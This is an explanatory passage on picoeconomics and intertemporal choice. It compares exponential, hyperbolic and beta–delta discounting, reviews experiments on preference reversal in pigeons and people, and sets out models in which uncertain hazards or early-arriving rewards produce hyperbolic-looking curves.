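# Picoeconomics: Bargaining Between a Person's Successive Selves

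## Why treat one person as a series of selves?

Picoeconomics is the study of how a person's motives compete and bargain with one another when each is strongest at a different time. The psychiatrist George Ainslie coined the word in the 1980s and used it as the title of a 1992 book. Ainslie (2006), in *Emotion*, explains it as "micro-microeconomics" (pico- means a millionth of a millionth). Microeconomics studies how people and firms deal with each other, and he wanted to analyze dealings within one person in the same way. His online overview of the field, Picoeconomics, describes it as an economic approach to psychology rather than a psychology of economics.

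Picoeconomics tries to explain a common kind of behaviour. The novelist John Cheever wrote in his journals that he woke at three in the morning disgusted with drink, and that each noon he reached for the whiskey bottle. The philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures uses Cheever to introduce the theory in a review of Ainslie's 2001 book, *Breakdown of Will*. Cheever's ranking of drink and sobriety changed between three and noon, and later changed back, although he had learned nothing new about whiskey. Ainslie's explanation starts from how people weigh rewards they have to wait for.

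### Three discount functions

A discount function is the weight an agent gives to a reward as a function of how long it must wait for it. The standard one in economics is exponential:

V = A × δ^D

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is the present value, and δ (delta) is the fraction of value that remains after each unit of delay, between 0 and 1. In Picoeconomics, Ainslie gives the example of a car that is worth $20,000 to a buyer today and $18,000 if she must wait a year. She discounts at 10% a year, so δ is 0.9, and the car is worth $16,200 to her if she must wait two years.

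The economist Paul Samuelson published this formula in 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he was looking for a scale of utility that would reveal how much more a person likes one thing than another, not just which she prefers. He wanted to infer the scale from how she spreads her spending over time. This required making satisfactions at different dates comparable, and he assumed a constant discount rate for simplicity. His 1937 paper called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind, but economists made it their standard model.

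Ainslie proposed a different shape in 1975. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein had found that animals with two sources of food divide their efforts in proportion to the rate, the amount and the immediacy of what each source yields. Ainslie applied this "matching law" to single choices. If value is proportional to immediacy, it is inversely proportional to delay, and the curve is a hyperbola. The usual version is:

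V = A/(1 + kD)

The constant k measures impatience, and the 1 in the denominator keeps the value of an immediate reward finite. With k = 1 per day, the first day of waiting cuts a reward's value in half. The fourth day cuts the remaining value by only a fifth, and the tenth by an eleventh. For an exponential discounter, every day of waiting cuts the remaining value by the same proportion.

Suppose someone with k = 1 per day can have 60 on a certain date (the smaller-sooner, or SS, reward) or 100 one day later (the larger-later, or LL, reward). Three days before the SS reward is available, it is worth 60/4 = 15 to her and the LL reward is worth 100/5 = 20, so she prefers to wait. When the SS reward is available, it is worth 60 and the LL reward is worth 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. Her preference switches half a day before the SS reward, when both are worth 40. Psychologists call a switch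 from LL to SS a preference reversal when it is caused only by the SS reward coming near. Ainslie compares it to walking towards two buildings, where the shorter, nearer one begins to hide the taller one behind it.

Hyperbolic discounting does not reverse her preference in every such pair. If the later reward were 130, it would be worth 65 even at the moment of choice, and she would wait for it however far away the two rewards were.

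An exponential discounter never switches between the two rewards, whatever her discount rate. With D days to go before the SS reward, the options are worth 60 × δ^D and 100 × δ^(D+1). The ratio of the second to the first is 100δ/60, which doesn't depend on D. She therefore prefers the 100 at every date if δ is above 0.6, and the 60 at every date if δ is below 0.6. Even if she is so impatient that she takes the 60, she never planned to wait for the 100.

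Many economists use a third form, quasi-hyperbolic or beta–delta discounting. It is exponential discounting with one extra penalty, β (beta), on everything that is not immediate:

V = A if the reward is immediate; V = β × δ^D × A if it is not

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used this form in 1968 to model how one generation provides for the next. In the 1990s, David Laibson applied it to a single life, with a person's later selves in place of the descendants. While both rewards lie in the future, β multiplies both and cancels out, leaving an ordinary exponential comparison. The preference can switch only when the SS reward becomes immediate and is no longer multiplied by β.

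In the table, each cell gives the value of the 60 first and of the 100 second.

| Days until the 60 is due | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Exponential, δ = 0.5 | Beta–delta, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 / 20 | 43.7 / 65.6 | 7.5 / 6.25 | 21.9 / 32.8 |
| 1 | 30 / 33.3 | 54 / 81 | 30 / 25 | 27 / 40.5 |
| 0 | 60 / 50 | 60 / 90 | 60 / 50 | 60 / 45 |

Beta–delta discounting keeps most of the convenient mathematics of the exponential form. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that economists chose it more for that convenience than for its fit with experience, though he is defending his own hyperbolic curve against a rival. Both the hyperbolic and beta–delta curves produce the reversal in the example, and experiments with people and animals have found such reversals many times.

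### Plans that do not last

Time consistency means that a plan preferred now will still be preferred when the time comes to carry it out. Samuelson had already noticed that his formula has this property, since a person who decides at the start how to spread her spending over a period will make the same decisions if she recalculates at any later moment.

The economist Robert Strotz turned the remark into a problem in the 1950s. He pointed out that an agent who reapplies any other discount function at each new moment will, for some choices, abandon her plans. He did not say which function people have. His paper, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* where Ulysses asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz wanted one theory to cover spendthrifts, thrifty people, and people who pay to regiment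 their future behaviour. The exponential model has the most trouble explaining the last group, because someone who expects to keep agreeing with her plans has no reason to pay for fewer options.

Ainslie has a simple demonstration of inconsistency, which Scott-Kakures quotes. He asks a room of people to choose between a cheque for $100 that they can cash now and one for $200 that they can cash in three years. More than half usually take the $100. He then offers $100 in six years or $200 in nine, and virtually everyone takes the $200. The hyperbolic formula yields this pattern for anyone whose k is above one third per year. (That is far more patient than k = 1 per day; k varies with the person and with what is at stake.)

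Inconsistency can cost a person money. In the example of the 60 and the 100, suppose the agent starts with a claim to the 60. Three days before the 60 is due, she values the claim to the 100 at 5 more than her own, so she would pay a trader to exchange them. Once the 60 is due, she values it at 10 more than the 100 and would pay to exchange them back. She ends up with her original claim, less two payments. Economists call such a person a money pump. Ainslie thinks people in competitive markets learn to value goods exponentially because of this danger, and that economists mistook this learned behavior for human nature.

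How an inconsistent agent fares also depends on what she expects of herself. She is naive if she wrongly expects her present preferences to last, and sophisticated if she foresees the change. The two kinds of agent may have identical discount functions, and three days ahead both prefer the 100 to the 60. The naive agent assumes that she will wait, so she does nothing and takes the 60 when it arrives. The sophisticated agent knows that she would also take the 60. Three days ahead, she values the 100 at 5 more than the 60, so she would give as much as 5 for an arrangement that put the 60 out of reach. If no such arrangement exists, she takes the 60 even though she foresaw that she would.

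These cases are the reason for speaking of selves. A momentary self is the person as decision-maker at one time, with the preferences held at that time. The term does not imply that a new human being comes into existence every minute, and the mathematics would be the same for a single chooser whose ranking depends on the date. But whether she wants the 60 or the 100 depends on when she is considering them. The self three days before the choice wants the 100 and can act first, while the self at the moment of choice wants the 60 and chooses last. Game theory is the study of situations in which several decision-makers want different things and each must allow for what the others will do. Strotz's problem has that structure even though it involves only one person. One could also divide an exponential discounter into momentary selves, but they would all agree about the two rewards, so the division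 would add nothing.

### Interests

Momentary selves are too brief to explain why the same conflict returns day after day. Ainslie explains this with the term "interest", which means the set of behaviours within a person that a particular reward sustains. He takes the word from politics and trade, where people speak of the coal interest or the environmental interest. A dieter has a dieting interest, which consists of everything she has learned to do because it leads to being slim and healthy, such as reading labels, walking past the bakery and eating before a party. She also has a dessert interest. Both last for years, and each prevails at different times. The dieting interest usually prevails in the morning, but the dessert interest may prevail when the trolley reaches the table.

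A person torn between chocolate and vanilla ice cream does not have two interests in this sense. Both flavours are available after the same delay, so dividing their values by the same 1 + kD leaves the one she prefers ahead however long the delay is. She may hesitate, and she may later wish she had chosen the other. But she has no predictable period ahead when she will want the flavour she now rejects, so she gains nothing by hiding the vanilla from herself in advance. The dieter does gain by keeping dessert out of the house. Two interests are rivals when their rewards are dominant at different times, which gives a person acting on one interest a reason to forestall the other.

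In *The Elementary Interaction of Interests* (2001), a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie likens the interests to roommates who each want control of the room. One interest cannot get rid of another just by offering more reward on average, because the other can undo the choice while it is dominant. Dieting may be far better for the dieter over a year than dessert is, but she will still choose dessert at the table unless she has done something beforehand to prevent it. But the conflict has limits, because behaviour that earns no reward stops, and so an interest that never prevails dies out. In *Picoeconomics*, Ainslie observes that an interest in getting drunk will fail if it carries the prospect of becoming an alcoholic, and that an interest in staying sober will fail if it rules out too much present comfort.

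The roommates are a figure of speech, because interests don't think or plan. When Ainslie writes that one interest forestalls another, he means that a person has learned certain behaviours because they protect a reward she would otherwise lose.

### Successive selves and coexisting parts

The idea of a divided person is much older than discount functions. Plato compared the soul to a chariot with one obedient horse and one unruly one, and Freud divided it into ego and id. Around 1980 some economists took up the idea. Thomas Schelling wrote that a smoker can act like two different people, one who wants healthy lungs and a long life and another who loves tobacco. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modeled a person as a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer.

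In Plato's picture, as in Thaler and Shefrin's, the parts exist at the same time and differ in character, with one always prudent and the other always rash. Ainslie's momentary selves exist one after another and can be exactly alike. In the running example, the same formula with the same k produced both rankings. The two selves disagree only because they are at different distances in time from the same rewards. So the self who plans on Monday to resist Thursday's temptation is no wiser than Thursday's self. She would give in if she were in Thursday's position, and she may be giving in to something else on Monday.

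Ainslie argues that two-part models, which contrast hot impulse with cool reason, fit only some cases. People also reverse their preferences when neither reward is close enough to arouse them. In experiments, subjects who would take $50 after a year over $100 after three years often reversed that preference when both rewards were delayed by another three years. He also objects that two-part models don't explain why reason or appetite wins on a given day. The hyperbolic account does better because the sizes of the rewards, their delays and k determine when preferences switch.

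Critics object that treating a person as a series of selves leaves out the struggle. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) credited Strotz for his work on inconsistency and on binding oneself in advance, but argued that no economist had yet dealt directly with self-control, which they considered the essence of the problem. Scott-Kakures makes a related point about akrasia, or weakness of will. The akratic drinker believes, even as he reaches for the bottle, that it would be better not to. His conflict occurs at one moment, but hyperbolic discounting by itself describes only conflicts between moments. By its formula, Cheever simply prefers the whiskey at noon. Scott-Kakures wonders whether the theory explains akrasia or merely represents it.

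The objection holds if we consider only the discount curve. A momentary self that compares one drink now with one productive evening later has a single ranking and nothing to struggle against. Ainslie replies that people seldom see the choice so narrowly. At noon Cheever can prefer this drink to this evening's work and still prefer a life of work to a life of drinking. Ainslie thinks Cheever's belief that he ought to abstain is what remains of a resolution he has failed to keep.

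## Do people and animals discount the future hyperbolically?

The bargaining account assumes that preferences reverse as a reward comes near. Researchers look for these reversals in two ways, which writers on the subject often confuse. In some studies, a person answers many questions on one day about rewards at different delays, and the researcher fits a curve to the answers. In others, the same person chooses between the same two rewards twice, once well in advance and again when the smaller-sooner (SS) reward is due. Only the second method can show someone abandoning a plan. The evidence for the curve is much stronger than the evidence for changes of mind, at least when the reward is money.

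### Pigeons

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. Pecking the green key brought two seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds. Pecking the white key brought four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute, so choosing the earlier food did not make the next trial start sooner. D started at 0.01 seconds for all the birds. For three of them, the experimenters raised it in steps to 12 seconds and then returned it to its starting value. For the other three, they raised it straight to 12 seconds and then lowered it in steps. The experiment ran for 320 sessions over eleven months.

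All six birds chose the small reward when it was immediate, and all six switched to the large one at some delay between 0.01 and 8 seconds. Exponential discounting rules out this switch, because the gap between the rewards was always four seconds. If value is proportional to seconds of food, the hyperbolic formula puts the switch at D = 4 − 1/k, which is below four seconds for every k. A range of 0.01 to 8 seconds is too wide to test that prediction, so the experiment is better evidence for the switch than for the exact formula. Four of the birds went back to the small reward when it became immediate again. The other two, one from each group, kept choosing the large one on every trial. No curve with a fixed k fits those two birds, because they had chosen the opposite under the same conditions months before.

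The psychologist James Mazur tested the curve itself in 1987. His pigeons chose between two seconds of food after a fixed delay and six seconds of food after a longer delay, which he adjusted until a bird had no preference. He then changed the fixed delay and found the new balance. For an exponential discounter, one more second on the shorter delay always balances one more second on the longer. The hyperbolic formula makes a different prediction. Setting A₁/(1 + kD₁) equal to A₂/(1 + kD₂) gives:

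D₂ = (A₂/A₁) × D₁ + (A₂/A₁ − 1)/k

Here A₁ and D₁ are the size and delay of the small reward, and A₂ and D₂ are those of the large one. Since A₂ is bigger than A₁, each second added to D₁ should require adding more than one second to D₂ to keep the two rewards equally attractive. Mazur's pigeons behaved this way. Ainslie credits Mazur with the version of the formula that most researchers now use.

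### People choosing on a single day

In 1994, Leonard Green and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different delays. When someone preferred the smaller, earlier sum, adding the same delay to both sums could reverse the preference. Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein found the same effect a year later in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*. Of their 36 subjects, 34 switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the experimenters shortened both delays.

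Kirby later had people bid their own money for delayed payments in a sealed auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under that rule, a bidder does best by offering what the payment is worth to her. Ainslie cites such auctions as evidence that the hyperbola's better fit does not come from people misreporting what they want. But for 62 of Kirby's 67 participants, the discount rate fell as the sum grew, contrary to both formulas, which apply a fixed k or δ to large and small rewards alike.

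A curve drawn from a whole group's answers can look hyperbolic even if everyone in the group discounts exponentially. Suppose one person keeps 90% of a reward's value for each month of delay and another keeps 50%. The average of their two values is 70% of the original after one month, 53% after two and about 43% after three. The average therefore falls by 30% in the first month, 24% in the second and 19% in the third, whereas an exponential curve would fall by the same percentage every month. Myerson and Green (1995), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, avoided this problem by fitting curves to each young adult separately. Hyperbola-like functions still described the individuals better than exponential ones.

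Kai Ruggeri and colleagues tested 13,629 people in 61 countries for five departures from exponential discounting, including a bias towards immediate rewards. In 2022, they reported consistent rates of these departures across the diverse sample. But each person answered on only one occasion, so the survey can't show whether anyone later changed their mind.

### The same person on two dates

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, explains what a one-day experiment leaves out. He separates three properties that a person's choices may have:

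- Stationarity: on a given day, her ranking of two dated payments depends on the amounts and the gap between the dates, and not on how far off both are.
- Time invariance: she would answer the same question the same way on any day, provided that she counts the delays from that day.
- Time consistency: her ranking of two payments on fixed calendar dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Any two of these imply the third. A one-day experiment tests only stationarity. Researchers who infer from it that people will abandon their plans are assuming time invariance, which most have not checked. A student who expects to be short of cash in December may be patient about next week's payments and impatient about December's. Her choices are not stationary, but if her forecast is right, she will not change her mind when December comes. *Time consistency and stationarity*, a philosopher's discussion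 of Halevy's result, finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity.

Halevy ran his experiment in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, where students could collect later payments without a special trip. Each student stated how much she would need next week to give up $100 today, and how much she would need in week five to give up $100 in week four. Four weeks later, she stated how much she would need the following week to give up $100 that day. A hyperbolic discounter might answer $106, $102 and $106. The first and third answers match because each involves giving up immediate money, and the second is lower because both payments are weeks away.

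In a second experiment, Halevy used a gap of five weeks and did not tell the students that they would choose again. The table sorts the students in both experiments by their $100 answers.

| Answers | Stationary? | Time consistent? | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equal | Yes | Yes | 41 | 22 |
| First and third equal, second different | No | No | 12 | 6 |
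| First and second equal, third different | Yes | No | 25 | 12 |
| Second and third equal, first different | No | Yes | 15 | 3 |
| All three different | No | No | 24 | 16 |
| Total | | | 117 | 59 |

In the first experiment, 56 of the 117 students were time consistent, or nearly 60% if differences of one dollar are ignored. The one-day test would have wrongly classified 40 of the 117: 25 as consistent who later changed their answers, and 15 as inconsistent who didn't. Only three students gave exactly the hyperbolic pattern, in which the first and third answers are equal and the second is lower. Five did in the second experiment.

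Of the 61 inconsistent students in the first experiment, 37 became more impatient when the money was due and 24 became more patient, a split that could easily be chance. Halevy thinks a need for cash explains many of the changes. Twenty-five students, including 18 of the 37, chose the immediate $100 over every later sum on offer at the start, four weeks later, or both times. If the cause were instead a strong and lasting preference for immediate money, they should have made this choice on both dates, but only four of the 25 did.

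In other experiments that Halevy collects, the share of people who are less patient about near payments than distant ones ranges from 17% to 54%. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, also asked people repeatedly over time to choose between a smaller, sooner (SS) reward and a larger, later (LL) one. Halevy cites the study as finding no evidence of hyperbolic discounting.

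### Effort and money

Money may be a poor reward for these tests. People can save $100 they receive today, or borrow if they want to spend sooner than they are paid. Their choices between payments on different dates may reveal only the interest rates they face, or how much they trust the experimenter to pay. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore asked people when they would rather do some dull work.

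The experimenters recruited 102 subjects at Berkeley for seven weeks. The work was copying blurred Greek letters and completing rows in the game Tetris, at a little under a minute a task. In the first week, subjects divided tasks between the second and third weeks at several exchange rates. At one rate, each task done in week two saved a task and a half in week three. In the second week, on the day the earlier work was due, they divided the same tasks again. The experimenters chose one of these decisions at random and held the subject to it. Everyone who finished received the same $100 at the end, so the choices changed the timing of the work but not the pay.

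The 80 subjects in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week two when they chose a week ahead, and 24.1 when the day came. Augenblick and colleagues used the beta–delta model to express this 9% drop as a value of β, where economists call a β below 1 present bias. They estimated β at 0.89 for work. For cash payments to the same people, they estimated it at 0.97, or 0.99 when they used only the three-week delays. All three values indicate a much weaker bias than the β of 0.5 in the earlier example of the 60 and the 100.

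In the individual estimates, 56% of subjects were present-biased about work, but 29% had the opposite bias and did more on the day than they had planned. The correlation between a person's bias about work and her bias about money was close to zero. If a single k or β governed all of a person's choices, the two biases would be correlated.

Halevy doubts that the contrast between effort and money is real. He notes that subjects made their early decisions about work in the laboratory and their later ones online, and that the random draw between decisions may have affected their choices. When Augenblick and colleagues repeated the study with separate groups, the drop was significant only at high rates of exchange.

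More recent experiments support the contrast. Participants in *Estimating Present Bias and Sophistication over Effort and Money* chose over three days how many typing tasks to do at various wages. All payment came on the third day, so the experimenters could vary the delay before the work separately from the delay before the pay. People took on 14% more tasks for a future day than for the same day, but bringing the pay nearer made no significant difference. Estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for effort and from 0.95 to 1.09 for money.

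Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer reached a similar result in a 2021 meta-analysis of 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all using experiments in which people divided a budget between dates. The kind of reward explained more of the variation in the estimates than any other factor, and studies with money often found no significant present bias. They also found signs that researchers had reported present bias selectively, and correcting for this narrowed the gap between kinds of reward.

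Risk may also hide some of the bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the decision was certain to take effect. Most experiments carry out only one randomly chosen decision, so they may underestimate how tempting an immediate and certain reward is.

### Other explanations of the curve

Several psychologists and economists accept the one-day data but deny that they reveal a hyperbolic discount function. Daniel Read proposed in 2001 that discounting is subadditive, which means that people discount more over a period when they consider it in parts. Suppose someone discounts a reward by 10% for any single month of waiting, whenever it starts, but by only 20% for three months considered as one wait. Considered separately, the three months would reduce the reward's value by 27%. If a researcher measures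 every delay from today, this person's monthly discount rate seems to fall as the delay grows, as it would under hyperbolic discounting. Yet she would never reverse her preference between two rewards a month apart. In three experiments, Read found strong subadditivity, but the discount rate for periods of equal length didn't fall when they started later. This is a serious criticism of curves fitted to delays of different lengths. It doesn't explain the reversals in pigeons or in Kirby and Herrnstein's subjects, because the gap between the two rewards stayed the same in those experiments.

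Ariel Rubinstein's explanation does cover a fixed gap. He suggests that people often compare rewards feature by feature and ignore a feature on which the two look alike. Today and tomorrow seem quite different, so the delay matters, but thirty days and thirty-one days seem much the same, so people take the larger sum. In 2003 he reported experiments in which people's choices were as hard to reconcile with hyperbolic discounting as with exponential. Wang and Olivola also found that attention affects the discount curve. Some participants bid the smallest future sum they would accept in place of an immediate payment, and others bid the longest time they would wait. The two auctions are equivalent in theory, but different curves fitted them best. Rubinstein's explanation still allows for conflict between momentary selves, since two dates that look alike from a month away will look different when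 the first one arrives.

The economists Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue that much of the curve comes from the difficulty of the questions. They asked people to value sums that shrank by a stated proportion several times over but were payable immediately, and the answers showed the same hyperbolic shape. People who made larger errors on these questions also departed further from exponential discounting in real choices about delay. This weakens the evidence for hyperbolic discounting from questionnaires about money. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the drop that Augenblick and colleagues found, because their subjects faced equally difficult decisions in both weeks and still moved work away from the present on average.

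Gibson suggests that someone may plan to do a task and then put it off because she is too optimistic, even if she gives the present no extra weight. His experiment used people's reactions to information about their own past choices to distinguish optimism from present bias. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with optimism.

George Loewenstein attributes impulsive choice to visceral arousal, such as hunger, craving or anger, which makes a person want something now. He and others have shown that aroused people choose SS rewards more often. But the earlier example of $50 and $100 suggests that arousal isn't the whole explanation, because people reversed their preference although neither sum was close. Green, Myerson and Macaux, in *Temporal discounting when the choice is between two delayed rewards*, found that a hyperbola-like curve still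 fitted choices between two future sums, and that people discounted less as the sooner sum moved further away. Ainslie adds that procrastination involves little arousal, and that some impulsive decisions, such as buying a house against one's better judgement, last longer than arousal can. He also points out that people often become aroused because they have found an excuse to give in, in which case the arousal is partly a result of the choice.

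### Adults who fit the exponential curve

Ainslie has since conceded that exponential curves fit about half of adults better than hyperbolic ones when researchers analyze each person's financial choices separately. Because animals and children discount hyperbolically, he infers that these adults once did too, and that they learned to compensate without changing the underlying curve.

This explanation risks being compatible with any result, because a researcher could count hyperbolic choices as confirmation and attribute exponential ones to learned compensation. Comparing children with adults can't show whether people learn to compensate, since adults who discount exponentially might have done so since childhood. Researchers would have to follow the same people as they grew up.

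A quicker test uses rewards that people have less practice managing. If adults have learned consistency mainly by handling money, they should be less consistent about other things. In the study by Augenblick and colleagues, nearly 60% of subjects had a β close to 1 for money, but only about 25% did for work. Ainslie's explanation predicts this gap, but so does the view that choices about money don't measure impatience, because people can save and borrow.

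Halevy notes that a student who remembered her first answer and stuck to it four weeks later would count as time consistent, though she might have been keeping a commitment to herself. Ainslie believes that many consistent adults compensate for hyperbolic discounting in a similar way, by treating each choice as one of a series. The most direct test would be to make the series hard to see. If Ainslie is right, these adults should become more impulsive, while people who really do discount exponentially would choose as before.

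## Can uncertainty about survival explain hyperbolic discounting?

An animal that buries food may lose it to a thief, and a person who lends money may never be repaid. Even someone who doesn't mind waiting therefore has a reason to value a delayed reward less than an immediate one. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time of losing a reward before it arrives. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) showed that an agent who doesn't know this rate can arrive at the hyperbolic curve just by allowing for all the rates she considers possible. If the same reasoning also justified preference reversals, a person who abandons a plan might be responding sensibly to risk, and there would be no conflict between selves to explain.

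### From an unknown hazard to a hyperbola

Suppose first that the hazard rate is a known constant, λ (lambda). In each short interval, the agent loses the same fraction of whatever chance she still had of collecting the reward. Her chance of collecting it after a delay of D is:

S(D) = e^(−λD)

If she cares only about the expected size of the reward, she multiplies its size by this chance. That is exponential discounting with δ = e^(−λ), so a δ of 0.9 per day corresponds to a hazard of about 0.105 per day.

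Now suppose that the hazard is constant but she doesn't know what it is. Sozou's result assumes that her beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k, in which low hazards are more likely than high ones:

p(λ) = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k)

Her chance of collecting the reward is now the average of e^(−λD) over every possible λ, weighted by p(λ). With the integrals running from zero to infinity:

S(D) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λD) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + D)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + D) = 1/(1 + kD)

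This is the standard hyperbolic formula, with the average expected hazard as k. The averaging is the same as for the group of exponential discounters whose combined curve looked hyperbolic, except that it is over possible hazards instead of people. An agent who knows that the hazard is 1 per day has about one chance in 22,000 of collecting a reward after ten days, but if 1 per day is only her average estimate, she has one chance in 11, because the hazard may be very low.

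The exact formula depends on the exponential prior. If she thinks every hazard between zero and k is equally likely, the average is (1 − e^(−kD))/(kD). This curve also falls steeply at first and then more slowly, but it isn't a hyperbola.

The economist Martin Weitzman used similar mathematics in 2001 to argue that governments should apply lower discount rates to the more distant effects of public investments. His uncertainty was about the discount rate itself.

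### What a survivor learns

Sozou's formula describes an agent at the start of a wait. If the reward is still there after τ (tau) days, she has evidence that the hazard is low. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, tells her to multiply her prior for each λ by e^(−λτ), the chance of lasting τ days at that hazard. The result is another exponential distribution, with a lower mean:

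k/(1 + kτ)

A person again chooses between 60 in three days and 100 in four, with k = 1 per day and a single hazard threatening both rewards. If she survives three days, her k falls to 1/4. The 60 is then available immediately and the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 1/4) = 80, so she still waits. The table compares her with someone who never revises k. Each pair gives the value of the 60 first, then the 100.

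| Days until the 60 is due | k stays at 1 | Survivor's k | Survivor's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 / 20 | 1 | 15 / 20 |
| 2 | 20 / 25 | 1/2 | 30 / 40 |
| 1 | 30 / 33.3 | 1/3 | 45 / 60 |
| 0 | 60 / 50 | 1/4 | 60 / 80 |

The survivor's two values stay in the ratio of 3 to 4. The ratio stays constant over time for any hazard, because the chance that a reward lasts from day τ to day T is S(T)/S(τ). Every reward she can still choose has the same denominator, so S(τ) cancels when she compares them.

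In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) separates risk from pure time preference, which is how a person would discount rewards she was certain to receive. He proves that, whatever form the hazard takes, an agent who updates by Bayes' rule is time consistent if and only if her pure time preference is exponential. Omar Azfar had already added exponential time preference to Sozou's model in 1999. The measured discount rate still fell with delay, and choices were still consistent. Azfar also noted that Weitzman's framework does lead to inconsistent choices. In Sozou's model, a reward's survival is evidence about its hazard, but in Weitzman's framework, the passage of time does not reveal the correct discount rate.

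Halevy's simplest illustration is a world in which some promises are good and others are worthless. Suppose half are worthless and the agent has no pure time preference. She takes 60 now over 100 tomorrow because the promise of 100 is worth only 50. If someone promises her a choice of 60 in thirty days or 100 in thirty-one, both sums depend on the same promise, so they are worth 30 and 50 and she chooses the 100. When the thirtieth day comes and the 60 is available, she knows the promise was good, and she waits one more day. On a questionnaire she would look like a hyperbolic discounter, but she never changes her mind. Sozou's argument can therefore explain the one-day experiments without implying that anyone will abandon a plan.

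### What a reversal would require

A new hazard that begins when the 60 arrives would reverse the agent's preference only if she had not expected it. She would have learned nothing about the danger of the fourth day from surviving the first three, so k would be 1 again. The 100 would then be worth 50, and she would take the 60. But if she had expected the new hazard, then three days ahead she would have valued the 100 at 100 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 12.5, less than the 15 for the 60, and would never have planned to wait.

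The assumption that each offer carries a new hazard does fit experiments that compare separate offers. An agent may choose the 100 when an offer is three days away and the 60 when another offer is immediate, without changing her mind about either. To reverse her choice on a single offer, she must plan as though one hazard covered the whole wait and then ignore what she has learned from surviving. Halevy considers a similar possibility, that people may bring to experiments a hard-wired rule suited to a world of unreliable promises.

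Some evidence suggests that people treat delay as risk. Halevy cites a 1956 experiment by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often after the experimenter strengthened their trust in the person making the promise. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's estimates of their chance of receiving a reward also fall hyperbolically with delay. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend the theory to promises that lack credibility, and add the resulting discount to pure time preference.

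However, uncertainty can explain all measured impatience only if people are very pessimistic. Most people in Ainslie's audiences prefer $100 now to $200 in three years. If risk were their only reason, they would have to think the later cheque would probably not be paid.

Death is an even less plausible source of the hazard. A person's risk of dying rises from about age 14, whereas hyperbolic discounting requires a hazard that falls. Halevy shows that someone's estimate of her own risk could still fall if she began unsure how frail she was and learned quickly enough by surviving. With an exponential prior, her estimate of the yearly risk falls only if it starts above the rate at which the risk grows with age. Adult death rates grow by roughly 9% per year of age, so her initial estimate would have to be above roughly 9% a year.

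### Rewards that may come early

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), the economists Dasgupta and Maskin pointed out that Sozou's model cannot explain why someone who plans in February to do her taxes on April 1 puts them off when the day comes. In their own model, the hazard is known and constant, but the agent is uncertain about when the reward will arrive.

Their example is a blackbird that can watch only one fruit bush at a time. Suppose raspberries worth 60 calories will ripen in three days and blackberries worth 100 in four. Each day there is a 50% chance that crows will strip both bushes. If nothing else is uncertain, the raspberries are worth an expected 60/8 = 7.5 calories and the blackberries 100/16 = 6.25, so the bird chooses the raspberries and sticks with that choice.

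Now add a one-in-five chance that a warm spell ripens all the fruit on the first day. The values at the start become:

- Raspberries: 0.2 × 60/2 + 0.8 × 60/8 = 12
- Blackberries: 0.2 × 100/2 + 0.8 × 100/16 = 15

The bird begins by watching the blackberries. If the first day is cold and the crows stay away, the raspberries are worth 60/4 = 15 and the blackberries 100/8 = 12.5, so the bird moves to the raspberries. It switches because there is no longer a chance of early fruit, which had added more to the value of the blackberries than to that of the raspberries.

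This reversal benefits the bird. Watching the blackberries first and switching after a cold day is worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 15) = 16, more than staying with either fruit. A bird that committed itself to the blackberries in advance would do worse.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the switch can go only towards the smaller, earlier reward when early arrival is equally likely at every moment and for both rewards. They extend the result to many, but not all, other patterns of arrival. If only the smaller reward might come early, a day without it makes that reward less attractive and gives no reason to switch to it.

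Dasgupta and Maskin use evolution to explain harmful reversals. Suppose animals can judge the size and usual timing of a reward but not the chance that it will come early. Natural selection might then give them an urge to switch that benefits them on average. In a laboratory where food never comes early, the same urge would lead them to abandon the better choice. Dasgupta and Maskin cite experiments in which pigeons could choose a large delayed reward, switch later to a small one, or peck a key that disabled switching. Few pecked the disabling key often at first, but many of the birds that kept switching to the small reward later learned to use the key. This fits the theory, but it would also fit any animal that discounts hyperbolically and has learned from experience to foresee its own reversals.

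Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable have described another rational reversal, in people waiting for something that may take a short or a very long time, such as a late bus. The longer they wait, the more reason they have to think it won't come soon, and at some point they should give up. Sozou's survivor, by contrast, has more reason for optimism as time passes without incident.

### Noisy forecasts

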